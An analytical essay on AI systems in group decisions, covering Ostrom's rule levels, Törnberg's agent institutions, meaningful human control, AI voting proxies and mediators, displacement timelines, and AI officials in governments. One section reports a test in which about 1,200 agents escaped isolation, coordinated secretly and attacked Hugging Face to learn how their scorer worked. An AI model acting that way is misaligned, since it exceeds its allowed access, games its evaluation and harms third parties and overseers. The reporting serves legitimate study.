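The best reply draws on the history of voting rights. Men who claimed to represent their wives' interests often did so badly, so women had good reason to demand the vote instead of better guardians. Similarly, if a digital mind could understand a law, suffer under it and argue about it, it would be hard to defend excluding that mind from an assembly because of its origin. But this reply supports including such minds in decisions, which people could do while still taking part themselves.

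Letting digital minds vote alongside people would create a problem that human electorates have never had, because digital voters could be copied. In a town with 10,000 voters, a company could outvote everyone else by running 10,001 copies of one digital mind. Before it could treat the new residents fairly, the town would have to limit copying or count the copies as fewer than 10,001 voters. The existing residents would have to make those rules at first, and in doing so they would largely decide who governed the town.

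## The view that people should set the aims and let AI systems do the rest

The town's rule for counting copied voters would have wider effects than any single election held under it, because it would apply to them all. This difference is the basis for a middle position between people keeping every major decision and handing them all over. On this view, people can leave most decisions to AI systems as long as people keep the ones that govern the rest.

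### Three levels of rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation canals without exhausting them. She distinguished three levels of rules. On a canal, operational rules settle everyday matters, such as which farmer may open the gate on Tuesday. Collective-choice rules settle who draws up the rota and how, perhaps by a majority vote at an annual meeting. Constitutional rules settle who may attend the meeting and how members can change the way it works. A farmer with a vote at the meeting has some control over the water even if she leaves the gate to a hired hand, who may have no control despite opening it every morning.

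Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, uses these levels to separate decisions about who has authority from decisions about daily work. He thinks that aligning each AI agent by itself is not enough, because agents that work together can develop aims nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. He proposes seven principles for the institutions in which agents work:

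1. Those who benefit from shared work should contribute to it.
2. Those with authority should answer for it, and others should be able to challenge them.
3. Jobs that call for different kinds of judgement should go to different bodies.
4. Reviewers should be independent of one another.
5. Institutions should reward criticism and correct errors.
6. People should set the aims and leave agents free to choose how to pursue them.
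7. People should revise the rules as they see how agents respond.

The principle on aims is that people keep authority over shared goals, priorities and acceptable risks. Törnberg adds that whoever holds this authority must answer to the people it affects. A committee of engineers that set goals for everyone else without answering to them would not meet this condition, even though all its members were human.

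### A research funder run by agents

Törnberg uses research funding as an example. A conventional grant panel decides in one step which problems matter, which approaches look promising and which researchers could carry them out. He attributes this to the scarcity of capable researchers. If agents could do much of the research, a funder could set goals, put money behind each, and let agents form hypotheses and try competing methods. The funder would then pay for progress that others had independently confirmed.

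A public funder might spend £100 million a year on medical research through 20,000 decisions, an average of £5,000 each. If the members of its council spent five minutes on every decision, each of them would need about 1,670 hours, roughly a full working year. Ostrom's levels suggest that their time would have more effect if they spent it setting the rules for these decisions.

| Level | What it settles at the funder | Who decides |
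|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | Whom the funder serves, who sits on the council, what agents may never do, how to change these rules | The legislature, after public debate |
| Collective-choice | This year's goals, the money for each, acceptable risks, what counts as progress | The council, with advice from agents |
| Operational | Hypotheses, methods, individual payments, choice of reviewers | Agents, with a right of appeal to people |

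The other principles mostly apply to the agents' level. Ten reviewers that run on the same model may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Törnberg would therefore draw reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. He would have agents judge whether a finding is sound separately from how much attention it deserves, which depends on people's priorities. Because an operator can copy or replace an agent, he would hold the operator accountable rather than the agent. An operator would earn credits by reviewing others' work and spend them to submit its own.

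These are proposals, and Törnberg says rules that work for people may not work for agents. He wants to test them by putting matched populations of agents under different rules. He has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that follows five of the principles, but he reports no results from it. Such experiments could show whether agents keep to the goals people set, but as he points out, they could not show that the goals were legitimate.

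Another familiar drawback of setting goals is that agents paid for measurable progress may neglect everything else, including discoveries nobody thought to ask for. Törnberg proposes leaving room for open-ended exploration and letting people revise the goals. The imaginary funder's council would have to decide how much money to spend on work without a set goal, and would need a way to notice when a goal had gone wrong.

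### Tracking and tracing

The council's decisions give it control only if the agents' work depends on those decisions in the right way. The best-known account of what this requires comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. Diplomats and campaigners took up the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions, adapted from philosophical work on when people are responsible for what they do. Putting a person in the loop is not enough to meet either condition. She may have too little information or too few options, as when her whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

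Under the tracking condition, good results are not enough, because a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had been taken in winter. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The funder's agents could have the same fault. Suppose the council wants treatments for diseases that mainly kill poor people, and the agents fund any project that mentions malaria or tuberculosis. The grants might look right for years. To find out whether the agents track the council's reasons, somebody would have to ask what they would do if a different disease began killing poor people, or if the council changed its mind.

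Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a system can fail this condition even when everybody means well. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the funder, the engineers might know that the agents overlook rare diseases, while the council signs an annual report believing that they don't.

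Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action, so both allow a great deal of delegation. But they are conditions for *human* control, which is weaker than collective control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can meet them while pursuing bad goals, and they leave open whose reasons it should track. A dictator who understood her weapons and accepted the blame for them would meet both conditions. For a group to keep its collective agency, the system must track reasons that the group has settled on by its own procedure. Ostrom's upper two levels supply that procedure, so the two accounts work better in combination.

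Liu and Xu instead divide the work by risk. They would let AI decide routine, low-risk matters alone, require human supervision of moderate-risk ones, and leave the final decision to people when the risk is high. This is sensible for surgery and weapons, where one mistake can kill, but it works less well for the funder. Each of its £5,000 decisions is low-risk, but together they make up the whole budget, and a slight bias in all of them could move £10 million from one disease to another without a person reviewing any of them. A council that controlled the goals and checked the totals would be more likely to notice the shift.

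### Proxies that vote for people

Some decisions are too numerous for people to make but too political to leave to a funder's agents, such as the order in which a city should repair 400 streets. One proposal is to give every resident an AI proxy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes how one might work. The proxy would learn a voter's opinions from her voting history and from conversations with her. When a new question came up, it would estimate her position, then vote for her if it was confident and ask her if it was not. She could correct its guesses, which would improve them and show her how far to trust it. She could also choose how often it checked with her. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on laws.

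The excerpt's best argument is that elected representatives also have to guess what voters want. A voter picks a candidate based on two or three issues, and the winner has to infer her views on the rest. An AI proxy would have far more information about what she wants. If everyone had an equally good proxy, people who now rarely vote might gain the most.

A recent experiment gives some idea of how accurate the guesses could be. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer talked to Americans for 45 minutes each. A language model then predicted from the transcripts whether they would support three policies on pay and hiring, with an average accuracy of 82%. This was a fairly easy test, since the interviewer had asked about those subjects. A proxy would often have to predict someone's opinion of a bypass from their opinion of the minimum wage.

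Such errors can change the result of a vote if they fall mostly on one side. Suppose 1,000 proxies vote on a proposal that 550 of their owners support, and 180 proxies misjudge their owners' views. If the proxies misjudge supporters and opponents at the same rate, they count 99 supporters as opponents and 81 opponents as supporters, and the proposal still passes with 532 votes. If they misjudge 140 supporters and 40 opponents, the proposal gets 450 votes and fails, even though the proxies are 82% accurate in both cases. Errors could well be lopsided if most proxies run on the same model, because the proxies would tend to misjudge the same kinds of people.

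People also change their minds. Suppose a woman tells her proxy in January that she opposes a charge on cars entering the city. In March her son develops asthma, and by the vote in April she would support the charge, but the proxy votes against it. The proxy could avoid this by asking her before every vote, but then it would save her little effort. It could instead read her messages and medical records, but Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, think this kind of observation destroys trust because it carries information out of the setting in which she shared it. Or the city could let people overturn their proxies' votes for a month afterwards. This would work for a road charge that had not yet begun, if she noticed the vote, but overturning a vote to demolish a building would not help if the city had already demolished it.

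If she has never had a view on the question, like the resident asked about the maternity ward, the proxy can abstain, ask her, or work out an answer from her other opinions. The last option attributes to her a view she didn't have, and she may later see how the proxy voted and take that to be what she thinks. The most basic worry about proxies, according to AI Frontiers, is the loss of the debate in which people form their opinions. Trivedi and colleagues add that a system that satisfies people's existing preferences also helps to form their next ones.

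Debates in a parliament of proxies would raise the same difficulty. If a good argument leads a proxy to switch sides, its owner's vote changes even though she hasn't heard the argument. But if proxies never switch, the debate has little point.

Trivedi and colleagues conclude that predicting people cannot replace their participation. Their main target is a single powerful system that treats everyone else as part of its environment, and the conclusion is less persuasive against a proxy that its owner can instruct and dismiss. One of their reasons still applies to such proxies. People change their behaviour once they know that a system is predicting them, and so would anyone with an interest in the result. A developer who needed permission for a tower would have less reason to persuade the neighbours, and more reason to word the application so that their proxies misclassified it as something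 the neighbours liked. This might not matter much for the street repairs, where most people have simple and stable preferences, but it would matter on questions where people need to hear each other before they know what they want.

### Mediators that leave the vote to people

An AI mediator helps people hear each other and leaves the decision with them. In the best-known experiment, published in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that public decisions get their legitimacy from fair discussion. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, mostly in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One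 model drafted several statements for the group, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members then criticised the winning statement and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a non-professional human mediator 56% of the time, a modest lead. Agreement among members also rose by about eight percentage points, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The second model was in effect a set of proxies, but its guesses only chose a draft, and members could object to it. This is much safer than using predictions to cast votes. However, the statements had no practical consequences, so members lost nothing by agreeing to one.

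Fulay and colleagues studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a result as fair. They recruited 181 people online in the United States to vote on a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants. About half talked to the AI interviewer before voting. After voting, about half saw a display that arranged other participants from opposition to support and played recordings of them describing their experiences, while the rest went straight to the result. These groups overlapped, so some participants had both the interview and the display, some had only one, and some had neither. The announced decision always went against the participant's vote.

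Among people who had not had an interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. These are large effects for a tool people used for less than an hour. The display also seemed to make people more willing to abide by the decision, by 0.34, but that result is less certain. It raised trust while barely changing what people thought of the policies, which is what losers' consent requires.

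The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation. But the display raised interviewees' trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, a quarter as much as it did for people who weren't interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and took the loss harder. If so, a city that invited everyone to tell an AI system their story would also raise expectations, and could disappoint more people than if it had never asked.

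The study by Fulay and colleagues also shows, unintentionally, how a mediator could mislead people. The decisions were simulated, and to make each loss believable, the researchers chose which profiles a participant saw so that average support matched the result they were about to announce. One participant suspected that the vote percentages were not real, but then heard their own recording in the display and concluded, correctly, that the profiles were genuine. A council could therefore use the same display to build trust in a result that nobody had voted for. The study also compared the display with almost no information, so a public meeting or a one-page summary of the arguments might have worked as well.

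### Computers in the group

Thomas Malone, who studies organisations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes in his 2018 book *Superminds* that people think about putting computers in the group rather than humans in the loop. He starts with a group of people, since groups have done nearly everything that humanity has achieved, and asks what computers could add, whereas the usual approach is to start with a machine process and look for a place to insert a person. He describes four roles for computers: tool, assistant, peer and manager.

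At the funder, a tool would search past grants, an assistant would draft possible goals, a peer would argue for a goal at the council's meeting, and a manager would assign work to members or set the timetable. Listing roles this way makes it easier to think of useful ones besides deciding and checking, but it doesn't settle how much power the computers should have. A peer with a vote is one of Moon and Boudreaux's enfranchised AI systems, and a manager that schedules the council's business controls its agenda. A group that followed Malone's advice would still need constitutional rules about which roles carry a vote.

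Combining people and computers does not guarantee better decisions. In 2024, Malone, Michelle Vaccaro and Abdullah Almaatouq published an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. There were losses in tasks that involved making a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Most of the experiments paired one person with one system, so they are weak evidence about councils. They do support having AI write the drafts and treating the choice among them as a separate job.

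### Can people set an aim without choosing the means?

Choices about details often determine what a goal means in practice, but the middle position assumes that people can decide what they want and leave the details to a system. Suppose the funder's council sets the goal of reducing the burden of cancer, and the agents have money for only one of two programmes.

| Programme | Lives saved | Average extra years each | Life-years gained |
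|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood leukaemia | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Lung cancer | 400 | 10 | 4,000 |

The agents should choose lung cancer if "burden" means deaths and leukaemia if it means lost years of life, but the council never said which it meant. Choosing either measure is a moral choice that looks technical, like the change to a screening programme in the regional health budget. Bachmann and colleagues find such choices throughout the development of AI systems. A developer who picks a training objective may be trading accuracy against fairness or cost, and the choice of a model's architecture affects how well anyone can explain its decisions later. Bachmann and colleagues want the people affected to have a say at each of these points, not only in setting the aims.

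The council could define "burden" more exactly, but it could not define every word for every case. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that more careful wording would not always solve the problem, because sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, yet don't make them equal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Even a complete list of her reasons may leave both choices reasonable. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, but here it wouldn't.

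Kozlovski thinks such cases are common, and that they cause problems for both tracking and tracing. A system cannot track the balance of people's reasons if the reasons do not favour one option. It could give every reason a numerical weight and add up the weights, but the system or its designers would have invented them. Tracing is a problem because nobody can properly explain the result. If a system recommends giving a kidney to patient A rather than patient B, and the doctor learns only that A is younger, she still doesn't know why A's youth outweighed everything in B's favour.

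The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work Kozlovski discusses, holds that people resolve such choices by committing themselves, so the woman who chooses the clarinet makes it true that she has most reason to play it. If a group can do something similar, the town that had to choose between a clinic and a swimming pool would partly be deciding what sort of town to be. An AI system could then take that decision from the town while following every aim the town had set. The system could instead detect these cases and pass them to people, but Kozlovski points out that it would be of little use if such cases are as common as he thinks.

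People also find out what their aims are by deciding cases. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials discover how much of one thing they would give up for another only by comparing actual policies, and that they seldom rank their values first and then look for a policy to match. A council that had spent years deciding grant applications might have learned that it cared about keeping at least one laboratory open in every region, while one that only ever approved a list of goals might not discover this until the laboratories had closed. As Trivedi and colleagues note, people need skills and information to use their authority, and much of both comes from doing the work.

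### How constitutions and boards manage it

Defenders of the middle position can reply that institutions have separated aims from means for centuries without drawing a clean line between them. A company's board sets the strategy, appoints a chief executive and approves the largest deals, but it doesn't choose suppliers. The drafters of a constitution write a few thousand words, and later generations run a country under it. Both arrangements work, so on this view vague aims don't make delegation impossible.

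This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people must settle every detail in advance. It also shows that the arrangements depend on people continuing to learn what their aims mean in particular cases. The Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution, adopted in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and Americans have been working out what that means ever since, from one court case to the next. Prisoners brought the cases, lawyers argued over them, and human judges had to decide whether a particular punishment was cruel. Boards learn in a similar way, because directors hear about lost customers and angry staff. When they hear only what the chief executive tells them, they can approve a strategy for years without knowing what the company is doing.

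The comparison supports a version of the middle position in which some cases are still sent back to people. At the funder, council members could read a random sample of 200 of the 20,000 decisions each year, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. If 2% of the agents' decisions involved an issue the council had not foreseen, the sample would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten decisions did, the chance would be about 10%, and those ten might be the ones that closed the last laboratory in a region. The council would be more likely to learn of them through appeals from the laboratory's staff, which is a reason to let staff appeal against the aim itself as well as the way an agent applied it.

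## How soon AI systems could displace people from group decisions

AI agents could take over a real research funder's grant decisions only if they could do the work, the funder let them do it, and the law gave them whatever authority they needed. These changes may happen at very different speeds. A system can be capable of a job for years before anyone gives it that job, and an organisation can rely on a system for most of its choices without giving it any formal authority. The evidence for the next five to fifteen years is strongest on capability, uneven on what organisations permit, and sparse on formal authority, because so few AI systems have any.

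### How long a task a system can finish

METR, a non-profit, tests AI models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals are first timed doing most of the tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

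GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 model, to be "at least" 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

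A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Growing from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, would take seven doublings. That would take about four years at METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, or about two years at the tenfold rate. The post forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Both calculations extend a trend beyond what METR can measure.

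Even a horizon of 2,000 hours would not mean that a system could do a town planner's job. METR times people who are new to a task, but a planner already knows which landowner might sell and why the last scheme failed. METR's tasks also have clear answers that software can score, while residents may disagree about what would make a clinic's location a success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judge the work as a whole.

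How reliable a system must be also depends on its role. Officials can use a system that produces a good shortlist half the time, because they can throw the bad ones away, but they could not let it sign building contracts. Systems are therefore likely to become useful for drafting and advising well before anyone could sensibly let them make decisions.

### The work that Claude "leads"

Displacement may well appear in AI companies before it appears in town halls, because AI companies get the newest systems first and have the staff to supervise them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). "Leads" means AL4,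 where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes tasks where AI does large portions under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic calls the index a prototype. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Anthropic therefore used its own product to assess that product's contribution. The scale can also make gradual progress look sudden. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level by August.

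A junior planner who turns a one-line request into a full draft and hands it to her manager "leads" that task in Anthropic's sense, even though she doesn't run the planning department. The index mostly measures what Ostrom would call operational work, so people could still set all of Anthropic's research priorities even if the score were high. The index still matters for Kulveit and colleagues' argument because it suggests how quickly an organisation can stop needing people to do most of a task.

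For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

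The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

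The report describes Anthropic as a company that people still run. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, most of the speed-up came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

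Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers a much shorter timeline from the report. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. He also accepts that someone looking only at publicly released models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The case for acceleration therefore relies heavily on unreleased models that few outsiders can examine.

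By speeding up work, AI could push people out of decisions even if nobody intends it. Suppose a research team meets every Monday to choose its next ten experiments, and AI then makes results arrive twice as fast. The team can meet twice a week, give each choice half as much time, or let an AI system choose some of the experiments. Letting the system choose will often be easiest, especially if it has already written the proposals.

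### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

Most capability tests examine one agent at a time, but some of the clearest evidence about AI systems acting as a group comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a METR report.

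The agents divided up work, gave one another assignments and shared what they learned. They also developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing it or calling a halt, and some took risks with their own tasks to produce information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents come fairly close to fitting List and Pettit's account of a group agent, since they pooled information and acted on it to pursue a common aim that no person had given them.

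The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They had so many transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents on the board were a small minority of those in the test, and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. These findings therefore don't show that every large collection of agents will organise itself like this.

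The incident weakens the assumption that running AI council members separately would stop them from voting together. In the earlier example, two AI seats out of five had half the voting power if they always did so. OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents separate. But those agents shared a simple goal, to pass their tests, whereas a council exists largely because its members' goals conflict. The agents' skill at pursuing a shared goal is therefore little evidence that they could settle which goals a group should pursue.

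Nobody at OpenAI had delegated the choice of whether to attack another company, so AI systems can displace people without permission. In this case, the displacement lasted days and people could stop it. A lasting loss of control over ordinary group decisions would more probably begin with organisations choosing to rely on AI, so it matters how freely they make that choice.

### The case for slow change

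The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares it to electricity and the internet, which had far-reaching effects but at a pace that people and institutions set. They treat inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting them as separate steps, and a laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first.

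Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. Owners who swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building, the jobs and the management to suit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need similar changes before AI transforms them, and retraining a workforce takes time however capable the model is.

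Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. After failures like that, hospitals have good reason to demand trials, and trials take time however fast the software runs. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from the power people choose to give it. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking them.

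Even if AI capabilities improve quickly, AI will probably displace people from frequent, measurable group decisions long before rare, disputed ones, because rare decisions give groups few chances to test it. A funder that makes 20,000 grants a year can compare AI agents with human reviewers in a few months. A town that builds one clinic a decade gets one or two chances in fifteen years, and by the time it knows how well the first clinic worked, the system that chose the site will be long out of date. Elections, public consultations and rights of appeal slow displacement further.

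The available adoption figures fit slow displacement better than fast displacement. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* reported Census Bureau data showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years, and all of them in about thirteen. New technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, so these dates are only a rough guide. The figures also probably overstate how many firms have handed over decisions, because they count a firm that uses AI to write advertisements the same as one that lets it set prices.

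Anthropic itself is at the other extreme. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at around 50 of the most serious. People cannot approve each action at that volume, so they set the rules and deal with exceptions, much like the imaginary funder's council.

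Less specialised users may be moving in the same direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent was working on its own for longer periods. But programmers can test code and undo a bad change, while a council often cannot undo a decision to build.

Liability is another reason for delay. If an AI system makes an expensive mistake, the injured party will sue a person or a company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but the principle would matter to a board considering whether to let an AI system approve mergers. Directors who remain answerable for a decision have a strong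 motive to keep making it themselves, or at least to keep giving formal approval.

Liability may not protect human control for long. If a diagnostic system became clearly better than doctors, a hospital could face a lawsuit for ignoring it, and liability would then favour delegation. Liability also gives councillors less reason to keep control than it gives surgeons. Courts may overturn a council's choice if it broke the rules, but they seldom award damages because it picked the worse of two lawful sites.

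Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI staying weak, so longer time horizons do not refute it. Its main weakness here is the comparison with factories. An office that already works by email and shared documents can add an AI assistant without altering its building, and officials who ask it for a shortlist need no new law, budget or vote. Their case for slow change is convincing about formal authority and risky decisions, but less so about agenda control, which a system can acquire because busy people find its drafts useful.

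### A minister, a director and a cabinet adviser

A few governments have given AI systems titles or seats that used to belong only to people.

| System | Position | Powers announced |
|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Minister responsible for public procurement, from September 2025 | A growing role in public tenders, under the prime minister's legal responsibility |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Member of the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the state investment fund, from October 2025 | A vote on board decisions |
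| National AI System, United Arab Emirates | Advisory member of the cabinet, from January 2026 | Advice and analysis, with no vote |

Albania's AI minister, Diella, holds the post only symbolically. It began in early 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Edi Rama, the prime minister, presented it as a minister that September, but the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running it. The constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, which rules out software.

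Rama promised to move decisions about public tenders to Diella step by step, to remove corruption. A system that chose the winners of government contracts would have considerable power, whatever its title, and so would anyone who could alter its instructions. An observer could judge whether Diella has come to choose the winners by checking how many contracts went to the bidder it ranked first and who could overrule it.

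SKAI's vote at Samruk-Kazyna is the least symbolic of the three powers on paper, since the fund owns much of Kazakhstan's energy, transport and mining industry. The vote is AI enfranchisement in Moon and Boudreaux's sense, but its effect on who can decide is modest. On an illustrative board of eight people and one AI that decides by majority, any five members can carry a decision, and 56 of the 126 possible groups of five contain only people. The people could settle any question without the AI, whose vote would matter only when they split four to four. It is also unclear how a court would treat a decision that passed only because of SKAI's vote, as company law generally reserves directorships for people or, in some countries, for other companies.

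The system in the United Arab Emirates has no vote, so it is formally an adviser. But the government also planned to give it an advisory place on the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. A single system that briefs the cabinet and all those boards could shape many decisions at once, and this kind of agenda control could give it more influence than SKAI.

In all three countries, leaders already in power installed the systems and could presumably remove them. These appointments are better evidence that governments want to look modern, or want a tool they control, than that AI systems are taking authority from them. They do show that including an AI system in group decisions no longer seems too strange to try.

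### What experts have predicted

Most surveys of experts ask a slightly different question from how soon AI systems could displace people from group decisions. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology developers, business leaders, researchers and activists about the year 2035. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports that 56% expected AI systems not to be designed so that people could easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives, while 44% expected the opposite.

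The sample was not random, and Anderson and Rainie call the exercise nonscientific, so the split cannot be generalised to all experts. The exercise also concerned the design of products people use in their own lives, and a person could have excellent control of her phone while an AI system chose her town's clinic. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest. One respondent, J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, put the issue well when he predicted that in 2035 society would be asking which humans are in control and whether they answer for their failures.

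Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) later canvassed 386 experts. Within ten years, 82% expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems, while 13% thought that would take 20 to 30 years. Once AI was significantly more advanced, 56% expected it to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24% expected it to do so for nearly half.

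The two figures of 56% come from different questions, so their agreement is a coincidence. The phrase "influence, guide or control" is very broad. A navigation app influences most car journeys in some cities, yet drivers still choose where to go. The result suggests that many experts expect AI to be involved in most decisions by the mid-2030s, but it doesn't show how many expect people to lose the final say.

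The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions of a panel that began in 2025 with more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Halving the experts' 80%, because 2050 is their midpoint, gives very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by that year.

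These dates fall well outside a fifteen-year window, but to count as AGI, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could write every shortlist a council sees and still be worse than a good barrister or novelist. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The forecasts therefore give much more reason to doubt that AI will do everything soon than to doubt that it will shape most group decisions by 2041.

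### Telling fast displacement from slow

A reasonable guess is that AI systems will do much of the drafting and advising for well-equipped organisations within five years, and will make many routine, reversible decisions within ten. Formal authority over major public choices could easily stay with people for the next fifteen years. The guess about drafting is the safest, because AI systems need the least improvement to do this work and nobody has to authorise it. The guess about formal authority could prove wrong quickly if a war or a financial crisis persuaded governments that group deliberation was too slow.

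Some of the most quoted figures will not show whether the fast or the slow account is right. Both accounts predict that more firms will use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor can accept longer time horizons without changing their minds. The following observations would distinguish the accounts better.

| What to watch | If displacement is fast | If displacement is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Some work reaches AL5, including the choice of what to research | Claude leads more tasks, and people go on choosing the research |
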